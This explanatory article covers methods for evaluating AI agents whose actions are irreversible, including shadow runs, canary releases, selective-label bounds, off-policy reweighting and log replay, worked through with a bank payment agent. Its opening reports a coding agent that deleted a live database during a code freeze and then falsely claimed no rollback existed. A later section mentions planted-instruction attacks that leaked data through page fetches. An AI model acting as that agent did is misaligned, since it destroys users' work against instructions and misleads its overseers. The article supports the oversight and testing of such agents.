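# Testing AI agents on irreversible real-world actions: shadow evaluation and live experiments

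## Irreversible actions and the ways to test an agent that takes them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, often over many steps. It may edit files, answer customers or move money. Some of its actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects, or that undoing them comes at someone's expense. An organisation that wants to hand such work to an agent needs to know how often the agent errs, but letting it act to find out produces those errors. Testers can avoid this with a shadow evaluation, in which they give the agent real cases and record its decisions without carrying them out. Or they can accept some risk and run a live experiment, in which the agent acts for real on some cases while people handle the others.

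It is not always easy to tell whether an action is irreversible. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. The project was under a code freeze, a standing instruction to change nothing in the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, and with it, Fortune (2025) reported, data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin asked about a rollback, and the agent's answer was that none was possible. That was false. LatestLY reproduced his later post, in which he wrote that the rollback had worked after all. (Fortune describes the recovery as manual; either way the data came back.)

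He could have known that the deletion was recoverable. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, and California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups. So whether the deletion could be undone depended on safeguards separate from the deletion itself, and the agent's account of what could be undone was not reliable evidence.

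### What makes an action reversible

Other deletions ended worse. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed the database, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season and months of work with it. These deletions differed in how much survived elsewhere.

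Besides backups, whether an action can be reversed depends on how databases are separated and how much time has passed. After the incident, Replit began to split development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on the development copy would not touch customers' records. Replit also lets customers restore the live database to an earlier moment, according to its *Data recovery* page. One of its plans keeps seven days of history, so a customer on that plan can reverse a bad deletion noticed on day six but not on day eight. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists cancellation windows for transactions among the things to plan before deployment. These also give staff a limited time to act. If a payment waits an hour before it leaves the bank, staff have an hour to stop it.

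In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into three classes, adapting an old classification from database theory. An action is reversible if a later action can restore the world exactly as it was. Creating a file is reversible, for example, because the file can be deleted. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further step leads to an acceptable state, as when a traveller books a ticket and can cancel it for a fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, as with a settled financial transaction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses the same three classes and also treats financial settlement as irreversible. In the wider sense of "irreversible" given above, booking the ticket and then cancelling it also counts, because somebody paid the fee.

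Zhai and colleagues use these definitions to derive the principle that once an agent has taken a compensable or irreversible action that turns out to be wrong, no better planner or model can remove the resulting harm. The proof does little more than spell out the definitions, but the principle is useful in practice. It implies that the only way to reduce the harm is to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation function or moving the irreversible step to the end of the job.

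*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever acted must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. Restoring a saved copy can also erase later work. In the paper's experiments, an agent edited a text file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all eight trials, this erased both the agent's mistake and the other person's work. A merge that compared the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the procedure left the file as it was for a person to resolve.

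It is also not obvious which class an action belongs to. Waghmare and Sufi published draft labels for 536 agent tools, on a five-step scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class. His review was not independent, since he co-authored the draft, but it suggests that operators should not rely on such labels without checking them.

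### Restoring the agent does not restore the world

When a new version of an agent misbehaves, its operators usually restore the earlier prompt, memory and settings. As Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, this repairs future decisions but does nothing about past ones. Zhai and colleagues explain why by dividing an agent's state into two parts. The first is its context and accumulated information, which are data inside the system that an operator can always roll back to an earlier point. The second is the changes it has made in other people's systems, inboxes and bank accounts, and what can be done about those depends on which of the classes above they belong to.

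Restoring the agent can even cause new damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that an agent restarted from a saved checkpoint writes slightly different requests than before, so the outside system treats them as new. If the agent had already sent a payment when the operator restored it, it may send the payment again. The remedy is to keep a record of irreversible effects outside the agent's memory and check it before repeating a step. Few builders seem to have done this, since only 27 of the 435 works in the survey had any rollback mechanism.

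### A bank's payment agent

The example from here on is a bank's transfer desk, where staff review customers' requests to send money and either pay or refuse each one. The bank is considering an agent that would look up the account, its history and the payee, and then choose between the same two actions. The staff's decisions and their outcomes are the human baseline against which the bank will compare the agent. Suppose that 1,000 requests arrive each day and that ten of them are fraudulent.

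The agent can make two kinds of error, and the bank can usually correct only one of them. If the agent pays a fraudster, the money is usually lost, because the fraudster has probably moved it by the time the bank asks for it back. If it refuses an honest customer's payment, the customer complains and a member of staff sends the money a day late. In exceptional cases, another bank may freeze the stolen funds in time, or a house buyer may lose the house because the deposit arrives late. Losing the sale also hurts the seller, who neither runs the test nor uses the system.

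### Five designs, in order of exposure

The bank can test its agent in several ways, which differ in who sees the agent's decisions and how many of them take effect.

| Design | Cases the agent receives | Who sees its decisions | What reaches the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded past cases | Testers | Nothing |
| Shadow evaluation | Real cases | Testers, and not the staff who decide the same cases | The staff's decisions only |
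| Approval pilot | Real cases | The person who must approve each action | The proposals that this person approves |
| Canary release | A small share of real cases, which grows if nothing goes wrong | Those who monitor the release, and customers through the result | The agent's decisions on that share |
| Live split | Real cases assigned at random | Those who run the test, and customers through the result | The agent's decisions on its cases and the staff's on theirs |

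Replay requires the fewest resources. The bank runs the agent on last year's requests, compares its choices with the staff's, and can repeat this whenever it changes the agent. In a shadow evaluation, the agent and a member of staff both decide on each new request as it arrives, but the bank acts only on the human decision. Medical researchers call this a silent trial when the cases are current patients and clinicians cannot see the output. Disagreement cases, in which the agent and the human baseline choose differently, are the instructive ones, but they are hard to assess because the agent's choice is never carried out and its result is never observed (the missing outcome).

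To keep anything from reaching the world, testers must do more than switch off the tools that change things, because an agent can also give information away while it appears only to read. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recorded runs of agents built on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including runs in which an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agent read. In 29 runs, they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that stopped only write actions covered 18 of the 29. A rule that also treated fetching a web page as possible disclosure once the agent had read data covered all 29, since a request for a page can carry data out. The bank's testers would therefore have to watch the agent's look-ups as well as its payments.

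In an approval pilot, a member of staff reviews each payment the agent proposes and confirms or rejects it, and only confirmed payments take effect. Any losses therefore reflect the agent and the approver together. They would be a poor guide to how the agent performs alone if the approver catches many errors, or to the approver's value if the agent rarely errs.

A canary release removes the approver and limits the damage by keeping the agent's scope small. Lonkar lists ways to limit that scope, by share of requests, group of users, kinds of tool, number of tool calls or budget. He also asks for a stop condition fixed in advance, a person with the authority to stop the test, and an agent that may not modify itself during it. These are proposals, and his only experiment is a statistical simulation. The bank might begin by giving the agent one request in a hundred, which is ten a day. If one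 request in a hundred is fraudulent, there is a roughly even chance that the agent will see no fraud in a whole week, so a week without problems would be weak grounds for increasing its share.

A live split differs from a canary release mainly in how requests are assigned to the agent. In a canary release, the bank would sensibly start with small transfers to payees the customer has paid before. If the agent then loses less money than the staff, that may only be because it had the easy requests. A live split assigns requests at random, so the two groups are alike on average except for who handles them. With enough requests, the bank can then attribute a difference in losses to the agent. The table follows the usual order of exposure, but a live split that gives the agent one per cent of requests affects fewer customers than a canary release that has grown to half.

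### The evaluation ladder

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that help run large online services by detecting, diagnosing and sometimes repairing faults, arranges test settings into a ladder. The lowest rung is static data, which supports offline analysis. The second is replay of past incidents, which adds realistic cases but keeps the benefit of hindsight. The third is a sandbox, a controlled copy of the environment in which the agent can use its tools and testers can see whether it recovers from faults. The fourth is shadow mode, in which the agent observes live incidents and changes nothing. The top rung is a canary in production, in which the agent takes narrow, reversible actions. Higher rungs do not replace lower ones, and "a claim may never be promoted above the highest rung actually evaluated".

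After three months of shadow evaluation, the bank can therefore report how often the agent and the staff disagreed, and on which requests, but not that the agent would have lost less money. In its separate grading of evidence, the survey puts a shadow workflow in the same grade as a user study, as proof that people use a system but not that results improved. It reserves the top grade for a canary or a production comparison that measures both recovery and adverse effects.

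Few systems have top-grade evidence. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, fourteen only advise, six investigate by reading data on their own, and two make changes without asking. None makes changes with a person approving each one. Neither of the two that act without asking has top-grade evidence. Zhao and colleagues say such evidence is scarce because "executed actions expose production to the error being measured". The only top-grade result they found was for Narya, an earlier system outside the audited group. Narya could choose only from a limited set of preventive repairs, and its builders tracked its results for fifteen months.

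The rule applies easily to the bank, but the ladder does not quite fit. Its top rung is meant for reversible actions, which is reasonable for software that restarts servers but does not cover payments. Lonkar suggests that shadow or approval-gated operation may suit agents that alter records or trigger outside processes better than live execution, but this leaves the bank without a test of the agent acting alone. The bank could try to make its payments fit the ladder by holding each one for a day before release, which would give staff time to catch the bad ones but would also delay every honest customer in the test.

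## What a shadow run can and cannot show

Suppose the bank runs its payment agent in shadow for ten days and records 10,000 requests. The agent and the staff choose the same action on 9,400 of them. Letting the agent act in place of the staff would have changed nothing in those cases, so the comparison depends entirely on the other 600.

| Requests | Staff | Agent | Fraudulent requests among them |
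|---|---|---|---|
| 9,400 | Same choice as the agent | Same choice as the staff | Makes no difference to the comparison |
| 300 | Paid | Would refuse | 60 |
| 300 | Refused | Would pay | Unknown |

The bank knows that 60 of the 300 requests that staff paid and the agent would have refused were fraudulent. Nobody knows how many of the 300 requests that staff refused and the agent would have paid were fraudulent, because the money never left. If none were, the agent would have made 60 fewer fraudulent payments than the staff. If all of them were, it would have made 300 − 60 = 240 more. The bank therefore cannot tell from the shadow run whether the agent decides better than the staff.

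Complaints do not settle the question. Some honest customers give up or pay another way, and a customer whom a fraudster has talked into a transfer may insist that it is genuine. (If staff refused a request and then paid it after a complaint, the table counts it as paid.)

The same unknown number, f, also determines how many honest requests the agent would refuse. It would refuse 240 honest requests that staff paid and pay 300 − f honest requests that staff refused. Honest refusals would change by 240 − (300 − f), or f − 60, which is also the change in fraudulent payments. The agent is better than the staff on both counts if f is below 60 and worse on both if f is above 60. The two changes match because the agent and the staff refuse the same number of requests overall. An agent that refused more requests than the staff could reduce fraud while refusing more honest customers, and the bank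 would then have to decide how much delay to those customers it would accept to prevent a fraud.

A report on this shadow run could easily make the agent look better than the evidence supports. The bank could truthfully report that the agent would have caught 60 frauds the staff missed, but it could not count the frauds that the staff stopped and the agent would have paid, because nobody finds out which of the payments they stopped were fraudulent.

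### Selective labels

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that testers check a prediction against. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) gave that name to cases where earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss the next hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

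Medical researchers encountered this problem decades ago. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the test that would confirm a diagnosis. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) give a recent example in *AI as an intervention*. Doctors diagnose structural heart disease with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about twenty times as much as an electrocardiogram (ECG). AI models may be able to detect the disease from the ECG alone, but testers can check them only on patients who had both tests. Because doctors had a reason to order the scans, the disease is probably more common among these patients than among everyone who has an ECG. A model whose alarms are mostly right for patients who had both tests could therefore raise many more false alarms when used on everyone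 who has an ECG.

At the bank, outcomes are missing only for cases where the agent would have acted and the staff held back. When actions are irreversible, missing these outcomes is worse than missing those for cases where the staff acted and the agent would have held back.

### Worst-case bounds

The range from −60 to +240 is an example of worst-case bounds, a method associated with the economist Charles Manski. The analyst fills in every missing outcome with its best possible value, then with its worst, and reports both results. Suppose the staff made k fraudulent payments that the agent would refuse, and refused m requests that the agent would pay. The change in fraudulent payments then lies between −k and m − k.

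More shadow data will not narrow this range. After 100,000 requests in the same proportions, it would run from −600 to +2,400, which is still −0.6% to +2.4% of requests. More cases reduce sampling error, but this range comes from missing outcomes, and the same share of outcomes would be missing from the new cases.

The range can be wider than necessary if the bank bounds the agent's score and the staff's score separately and then subtracts. Suppose the bank counts correct decisions, meaning honest requests paid and fraudulent ones refused, and 200 of the 9,400 agreed cases were refusals. The bank does not know how many of those 200 were fraudulent either. Subtracting the separate bounds gives a range from 680 fewer correct decisions by the agent than by the staff to 320 more. But each end of that range counts the same 200 requests as fraudulent when scoring one side and honest when scoring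 the other. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by bounding the difference directly. The 200 agreed refusals then cancel out, and the range shrinks to between 480 fewer and 120 more.

To narrow the range further, the bank needs outside information or an assumption. If it knew that one request in a hundred is fraudulent, the rate assumed at the start of the example, it would expect about 100 frauds in 10,000 requests. Sixty of them are among the payments that the agent would have refused, so at most about 40 can be among the staff's 300 refusals. The change in fraudulent payments would then lie between −60 and about −20, which means the agent would make fewer fraudulent payments than the staff. But a real bank finds fraud mainly among the payments it makes, so it seldom knows the total.

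*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses a weaker assumption, which limits how far the unseen outcomes may differ from the seen ones. Suppose staff also paid many requests whose records look just like those of the 300 they refused, and 5% of those payments proved fraudulent. At that rate, the 300 would contain 15 frauds. Staff presumably had some reason to refuse them, so the true rate is probably higher. If it is up to three times as high, the 300 contain at most 45 frauds and the agent still does better than the staff, but the staff do better if it is more than four times as high. The shadow data cannot show which is true, but an experienced fraud investigator may have a view on whether staff can spot fraud that well.

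Worst-case bounds are sometimes decisive without such an assumption. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose between demanding cash bail from an arrested person and accepting a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment produced risk scores for each case, and a further rule turned the scores into a recommendation. Judges saw the recommendation in a random selection of hearings. They made every decision themselves, so the formula's record in the remaining hearings is much like that of an agent in shadow.

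In the 943 hearings where the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge and the formula disagreed about 30% of the time. The formula would have required cash from 195 people to whom the judge gave a signature bond, and given a signature bond to 89 from whom the judge required cash. Outcomes are missing only for those 89. Even if the formula had been right about all of them, it would have made more errors than the judge unless at least 53 of the 195 misbehaved. The published analysis, which is more elaborate than this arithmetic, shows that the formula alone would have misclassified significantly more people than the judges did, whether the researchers counted missed court dates or new violent crime. A large language model also did worse than the judges in that analysis.

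These bounds are informative largely because the formula was harsher than the judges, so the outcome was known in most of the cases where they disagreed. When an agent is more willing to act than the staff, more outcomes are missing and the bounds are wider.

### Reweighting past decisions

Staff are not perfectly consistent, and they will sometimes pay a request much like one they refused last week. Off-policy evaluation uses this variation to estimate how a new way of deciding would have performed from records of the old way. Its simplest version is inverse probability weighting. The analyst keeps the cases in which staff happened to do what the agent would have done, and gives each one more weight the less likely staff were to do it. The estimated average loss under the agent is

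V = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ 1(aᵢ = gᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] × yᵢ

Here n is the number of cases, and xᵢ is what the bank recorded about request i. The staff's action is aᵢ, the agent's choice is gᵢ, and yᵢ is the loss that followed, counted as 1 for a fraudulent payment and 0 otherwise. The term 1(aᵢ = gᵢ) equals 1 when the two choices match and 0 when they differ. The probability that staff take action aᵢ on a request with record xᵢ is p(aᵢ | xᵢ).

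In a hypothetical batch, the agent would pay all 1,000 requests. Staff are wary of payees the customer has never paid before.

| | New payees | Known payees |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 900 |
| Probability that staff pay | 20% | 90% |
| Requests paid | 20 | 810 |
| Frauds among those paid | 2 | 9 |
| Weight of each paid request | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11 |
| Estimated frauds if all were paid | 10 | 10 |

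The estimate is 20 frauds in 1,000 requests, or 2%. It counts each paid request to a new payee as five, because staff paid so few of these riskier requests. Without this weighting, the fraud rate among the payments that staff made, 11 in 830, would suggest about 13 frauds, which is too low.

It also multiplies chance variation by five. The estimate for new payees is based on only two observed frauds. With one observed fraud it would have been 5, and with three it would have been 15.

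The method fails completely where staff never took the action the agent proposes. Suppose staff refuse every transfer from an account whose phone number changed that morning, and the agent would pay some of them. Staff never paid such a request, so the records don't show what happens when one is paid. The formula gives no warning of this. It adds zero to the sum whenever the agent's choice differs from the staff's, so each of these payments counts as if it had been safe. An analyst who looks only at the total could conclude that the agent handles such requests perfectly.

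The missing condition, which statisticians call positivity or overlap, is that every kind of case must have had some chance of receiving each action. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption is rarely reasonable when labels are selective, because cases that people find easy to decide against never produce an outcome. At a payments desk, those cases would include the most blatant frauds, so reweighting the staff's decisions will not find a weakness that makes the agent let one through.

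Weighting also goes wrong when nobody knows the probabilities. The table simply states that staff pay 20% of requests to new payees. A real bank would have to estimate that figure from its records, and records leave things out. Suppose staff telephone all 100 customers, pay the 20 who explain the transfer clearly and refuse the 80 who sound coached. If 32 of those 80 requests are fraudulent, paying everyone would produce 34 frauds, but the formula still gives 10. The outcome depended on the phone call, and the bank did not record it. (Had it done so, the analyst would have seen that staff never paid anyone who sounded coached, and that positivity had failed too.)

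Jung, Feller and Shroff (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, warn that in such circumstances the predicted and actual effects of a new policy "can diverge sharply". A newer paper, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), still gives only ranges when decision-makers have information that is missing from the data. To get a single estimate, it assumes overlap, and also that, among cases with the same record, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been.

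There is still a good case for using off-policy evaluation. Joshi and colleagues recommend it alongside silent trials as preparation for a randomised trial, and complain that developers of medical AI hardly know it. They also say users must check how sensitive the results are to assumptions that may not hold. A sensible check for the bank would be to list the kinds of request that staff almost never pay and see how many of them the agent would pay.

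### Borrowing the decisions of lenient judges

One way to get around unrecorded information is to use differences between the people who decide. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) did this to study whether an algorithm that predicts crime could choose better than judges which defendants to jail before trial and which to release. They had outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released, and judges see things in court that are not in any database.

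Some judges release many more defendants than others, and the courts assigned cases to judges effectively at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore face similar defendants, so researchers can observe how some people whom a strict judge would have jailed behave when a lenient judge releases them.

Lakkaraju and colleagues exploit this with a technique they call contraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of lenient judges and a group of strict ones each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judges release 900, of whom 90 commit a crime. The strict judges release 800, of whom 75 do. The analyst takes the lenient judges' 900 releases and counts as jailed the 100 that the algorithm rates most dangerous. If 30 of those 100 committed crimes, 60 such people remain among the other 800. That is a fifth fewer than under the strict judges, at the same release rate. The analyst can count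 these crimes from the records because the algorithm only chose among people who had actually been released.

Kleinberg and colleagues report that one policy simulation showed crime reductions of up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or jailing reductions of up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These estimates require more assumptions than the comparison just described. Evaluating a policy that releases people whom judges jailed requires an estimate of what they would have done if released, and contraction can only test an algorithm that is stricter than the lenient judges.

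Contraction also leaves some doubt about how much of the result is due to the algorithm. In the invented example, lenient judges had already screened the defendants using whatever they noticed in court, and the algorithm then chose among those they had released, so the figure of 60 crimes depends on both. Crediting the algorithm alone requires assuming that lenient and strict judges assess defendants equally well and differ only in how much risk they accept.

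That assumption may be wrong. One judge may go mainly by the seriousness of the charge and another by the defendant's criminal record. *Multi margin selection in leniency designs* points out that two such judges can have identical release rates and still treat different people differently, so a single scale from strict to lenient can't describe them. Random assignment protects the basic comparison between two groups of judges from this objection, but not methods that treat leniency as a scale and extrapolate along it to people whom almost no judge releases.

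Judges may also care about more than total crime. An algorithm could reduce the total while releasing more violent offenders or widening racial disparities, and a judge who avoided those outcomes would look worse than the algorithm if only total crime were compared. Kleinberg and colleagues found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and say an algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

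The Dane County trial and the bail simulations reached different results, but they also tested different things. The trial tested a formula based on age and nine facts about criminal history, combined with a fixed rule that was harsher than the judges. The simulations held either jailing or crime at its existing level and estimated how much the other could fall. An algorithm could well beat judges when it may jail only as many people as they do, while a different one loses because its rule demands cash bail too often. A bank should therefore evaluate the exact version and threshold it means to use.

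Results for an algorithm alone also do not predict what happens when people keep the final decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the evidence on courts that use such tools and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

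The bank could use this method if requests go to whichever member of staff is free. Lenient staff would then have paid some requests of the kinds their colleagues refuse, and the bank could see how those payments turned out. It could also compare the frauds paid by staff who pay 94% of requests with those paid by staff who pay 98%, then extend the trend to 100%. This would give a rough estimate of the total number of frauds, the figure that narrowed the range to between −60 and −20. The method would not work if supervisors send suspicious requests to the most experienced staff, because lenient and strict staff would then have handled different kinds of requests.

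### No failures in n cases

A shadow run may also find no failures. Suppose the bank checks whether the agent proposes sending money to an account other than the one the customer named. The bank can see this error in the proposed action itself, so it doesn't need to know the outcome. Even if the bank finds no such errors in 10,000 requests, the agent's true error rate may still be above zero.

Let p be the true failure rate, and suppose the n cases are independent. The probability that one case passes without failure is 1 − p, and the probability that all of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank looks for the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean run:

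(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For n = 100, the rule gives 3%, while the exact answer is 2.95%. If the true rate were higher than this bound, a run of that length would be clean less than one time in twenty.

For the bank's 10,000 requests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At 1,000 requests a day, an agent failing at that rate would misdirect a payment roughly every three days, which may be far too often. To lower the bound to one in a million, the bank would need three million cases without a failure, or more than eight years of requests. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

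The rule applies only to cases in which the failure could have occurred. For the rate at which the agent pays fraudsters, n must be the number of fraudulent requests. If one request in a hundred is fraudulent, 10,000 requests contain about 100 frauds, and a perfect record on them would put the bound at 3% of frauds. The usable number is even smaller because the shadow run reveals only the frauds that staff paid, and those may not resemble the ones that staff caught.

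It is also easy to overestimate how independent the test cases are. If a criminal group sends 500 nearly identical requests, the bank learns little more from them than it would from one. The same is true of copies of a routine monthly payment. Attackers add to the problem by searching for whatever the test did not include, and once they find a request that fools the agent, they can send it again.

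### When shadow evidence is enough

Shadow evidence is strongest when an error can be recognized without seeing its consequences. If a customer asks to send £500 and the agent proposes £5,000, the bank can tell that the proposal is wrong without making the payment. Enough such errors justify rejecting the agent on the shadow run alone. When errors are less obvious, experts can review the cases where the agent's proposal differed from the action taken, but their opinion is still a substitute for the missing outcome.

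A shadow run can also be enough when the worst case is acceptable. Suppose staff had refused only 50 requests that the agent would pay, with the other figures unchanged. The change in fraudulent payments would then lie between −60 and −10, so the agent would reduce fraud whatever the missing outcomes were. The number of honest requests refused would rise by 190 to 240. The bank could then decide whether the reduction in fraud justified the extra refusals, provided it had also checked that the results from ten days of data were not due to chance.

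If the range includes both good and bad results, reweighting or a comparison between lenient and strict staff may still give an answer. Both methods require that staff took the agent's proposed action in enough similar cases. Reweighting also requires records of what guided their decisions, while the comparison requires that cases were assigned to staff almost at random. The agent tested must also be the one the bank will use.

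All these methods assume that outcomes would stay the same if the agent took over. That may not hold for fraud, because fraudsters can learn which requests the agent accepts once it controls payments. During the shadow run, staff still make the decisions, so fraudsters have no reason to adapt to the agent. The methods also treat each case as a single decision, but when an agent acts in many steps, each step can change the situation it faces at the next.

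For the original 300 refusals, the worst-case range includes both a useful reduction in fraud and a serious increase. If staff never pay requests of that kind, reweighting cannot show how many are fraudulent. To find out, the bank would have to pay a few at random in a small live trial and accept that it might lose some of the money.

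## Replaying past cases for agents that act in many steps

The calculations so far treat each payment request as a single decision. In practice, the bank's agent would look things up and ask the customer questions before paying or refusing, and what it learns at each step depends on what it did before. This makes replay much harder to interpret.

Suppose a member of staff once handled a £2,000 request in four steps, and the bank now replays the case with the agent.

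| Step | What the employee did | What came back | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the account | Enough money to pay | The same |
| 2 | Looked up the payee | No earlier payments | The same |
| 3 | Asked what the money was for | A deposit on a flat | Asks whether someone has phoned and told the customer to pay |
| 4 | Paid | A fraud report two days later | Unknown |

The agent's first two steps match the employee's, so the testers can give it the recorded replies. At the third step, it asks the customer something that nobody asked her, and her recorded reply, about a flat, doesn't answer the question. She might have admitted that a caller was coaching her, and the agent might then have refused the payment, or she might have lied and the agent might have paid. Without her answer, the bank can't know how the agent would have reacted or what would have followed.

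Some departures from the record don't invalidate the replay. If the agent looks up the payee before the account, the bank can answer both queries from its database as it stood that day. But the bank cannot supply replies that depend on someone's reaction or on a change the agent would have made. A shadow run on current cases has the same limitation, because the customer is answering the employee's questions, not the agent's.

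Longer tasks give the agent more chances to depart from the record. If it had a 95% chance of matching the record at each step, independently of the other steps, it would match the whole record in 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of four-step cases, but only 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13% of forty-step cases.

### Agree, stop or continue

In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) work out how much we can still learn from a log. They consider an organisation that already runs an agent and wants to change something, such as the model or a rule about which actions the agent may take. They replay each recorded episode up to the first step where the changed system would act differently, and sort the episodes by what happens at that step.

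An episode agrees if the changed system never departs from the record, in which case the recorded result stands. An episode stops if the changed system departs from the record by ending the episode. No further replies are needed, but the organisation must decide what a stop counts as. An episode continues if the changed system does something else and carries on, as the bank's agent does when it asks its new question, and in this case the log does not contain what comes next.

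The harm rate after the change is then

q = q₀ + m × p

Here q₀ is the share of episodes in which the log already establishes harm under the new system, m is the share in which the log leaves the outcome open, and p is the unknown harm rate among those open episodes. Since p can be anything from 0 to 1, the log alone gives worst-case bounds of q₀ and q₀ + m on the overall harm rate.

This reasoning depends on several assumptions. Nothing except the rules may change, so a bank that also rewrote its fraud warnings in the same week could not use last month's log. The agent must not know about the change before it takes effect. Testers must also be able to work out from the log what the old and new rules would each do at every step.

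The organisation also has to declare the value of a stop, and a convenient choice can make the result look better than it is. In one experiment, Zhao, Xu and colleagues assumed that stopping an episode prevented any later harm, and replay gave a harm rate of 3.9%. But the rule had stopped 37.2% of episodes before any harm occurred. If a fraction r of those episodes later led to harm, the true rate would be 3.9% + 37.2% × r, which passes 10% once r exceeds about 0.16. The bank has the same problem, since a customer whose payment it refuses may send the money from an account elsewhere.

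### What the log must record

A log that records only whether an episode ended in harm is often inadequate, even for episodes that the new agent would have stopped early. Suppose the log shows that the old agent disclosed a customer's details at some point in a four-step case, and the new agent would have ended the case at step three. That would have prevented a disclosure at step four but not one at step two, and the log doesn't show when the disclosure happened. Collecting more episodes does not help if their logs also omit the step at which harm occurred.

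Zhao, Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Two episodes may be logged as identical only if they would contribute equally to the result under the changed system. They also found that when the log recorded harm step by step, 300 episodes were enough to certify, at 95% confidence, that a rule which stops risky episodes would keep harm below 6.4%. Without that detail, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%.

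In their experiments, the log also needed the risk score for each step and, if cost was in question, the cost of each step. For any change that requires running the agent again, the log had to include the agent's exact inputs, random seeds and server settings. The same model reproduced all 99 test episodes under the original server settings but only two when the researchers changed how the server carried out its calculations. An operator can sometimes reconstruct a missing field. For example, in a simulated airline booking system, the researchers recovered the timing of every harmful change by running their checker over the recorded tool calls.

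### Rerunning from saved states

For episodes that continue, the obvious remedy is to return to the moment of departure and let the agent carry on. Zhao, Xu and colleagues tried this with an agent that carried out command-line tasks in a sandbox, in at most 15 steps. They counted an episode as harmful if the agent broke any of four rules, including rules against using the network and altering files outside its workspace. While recording 7,200 episodes, they saved a copy of the sandbox before each step that a second model scored above about 90 out of 100 for risk.

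They then considered two versions of a new rule that would refuse risky commands and let the agent try something else. The log contained no refusals, so they could not use it to see how the agent would react to one. The researchers restored the sandbox at the first command each version would have refused, issued the refusal and let the agent continue. They fixed their predictions before examining 7,200 complete runs under each version. They call these runs live, although the runs still took place in the sandbox.

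| | Lighter version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which it refused a command | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate, live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Harm rate if a refusal counts as the end of the episode | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Harm rate if the refused command is skipped and the rest of the record kept | 31.1% | 19.0% |

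The researchers had decided in advance to approve a version only if they could be confident that harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%. They could not decide on either version from the log alone. With the reruns, they rejected the lighter version and approved the stricter one, the same decisions they would have made from the live runs. Treating each refusal as the end of the episode would have reversed both decisions, because it puts the lighter version's harm just under the limit and the stricter version's success rate at 33.4%, below the 37% minimum.

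For the stricter version, the log was enough to determine the outcomes of 4,271 episodes, 387 of them harmful. In another 92, the refusal came at the last step, and 23 of those were already harmful. The remaining 2,837 had to be rerun, and 730 of them ended in harm. The overall harm rate was (387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200, or 15.8%.

The reruns for both versions took 31,706 calls to the agent, against 204,875 for the full live runs. A fairer comparison is with a smaller live test, just large enough to reach both decisions in 90% of random samples. That test would have needed twice as many calls as the reruns, but less than half as many as the log and the reruns together, so the method saves money only if the log exists anyway. The saved states also took up 441 gigabytes of storage, although the researchers calculated afterwards that 173 would have been enough to estimate harm.

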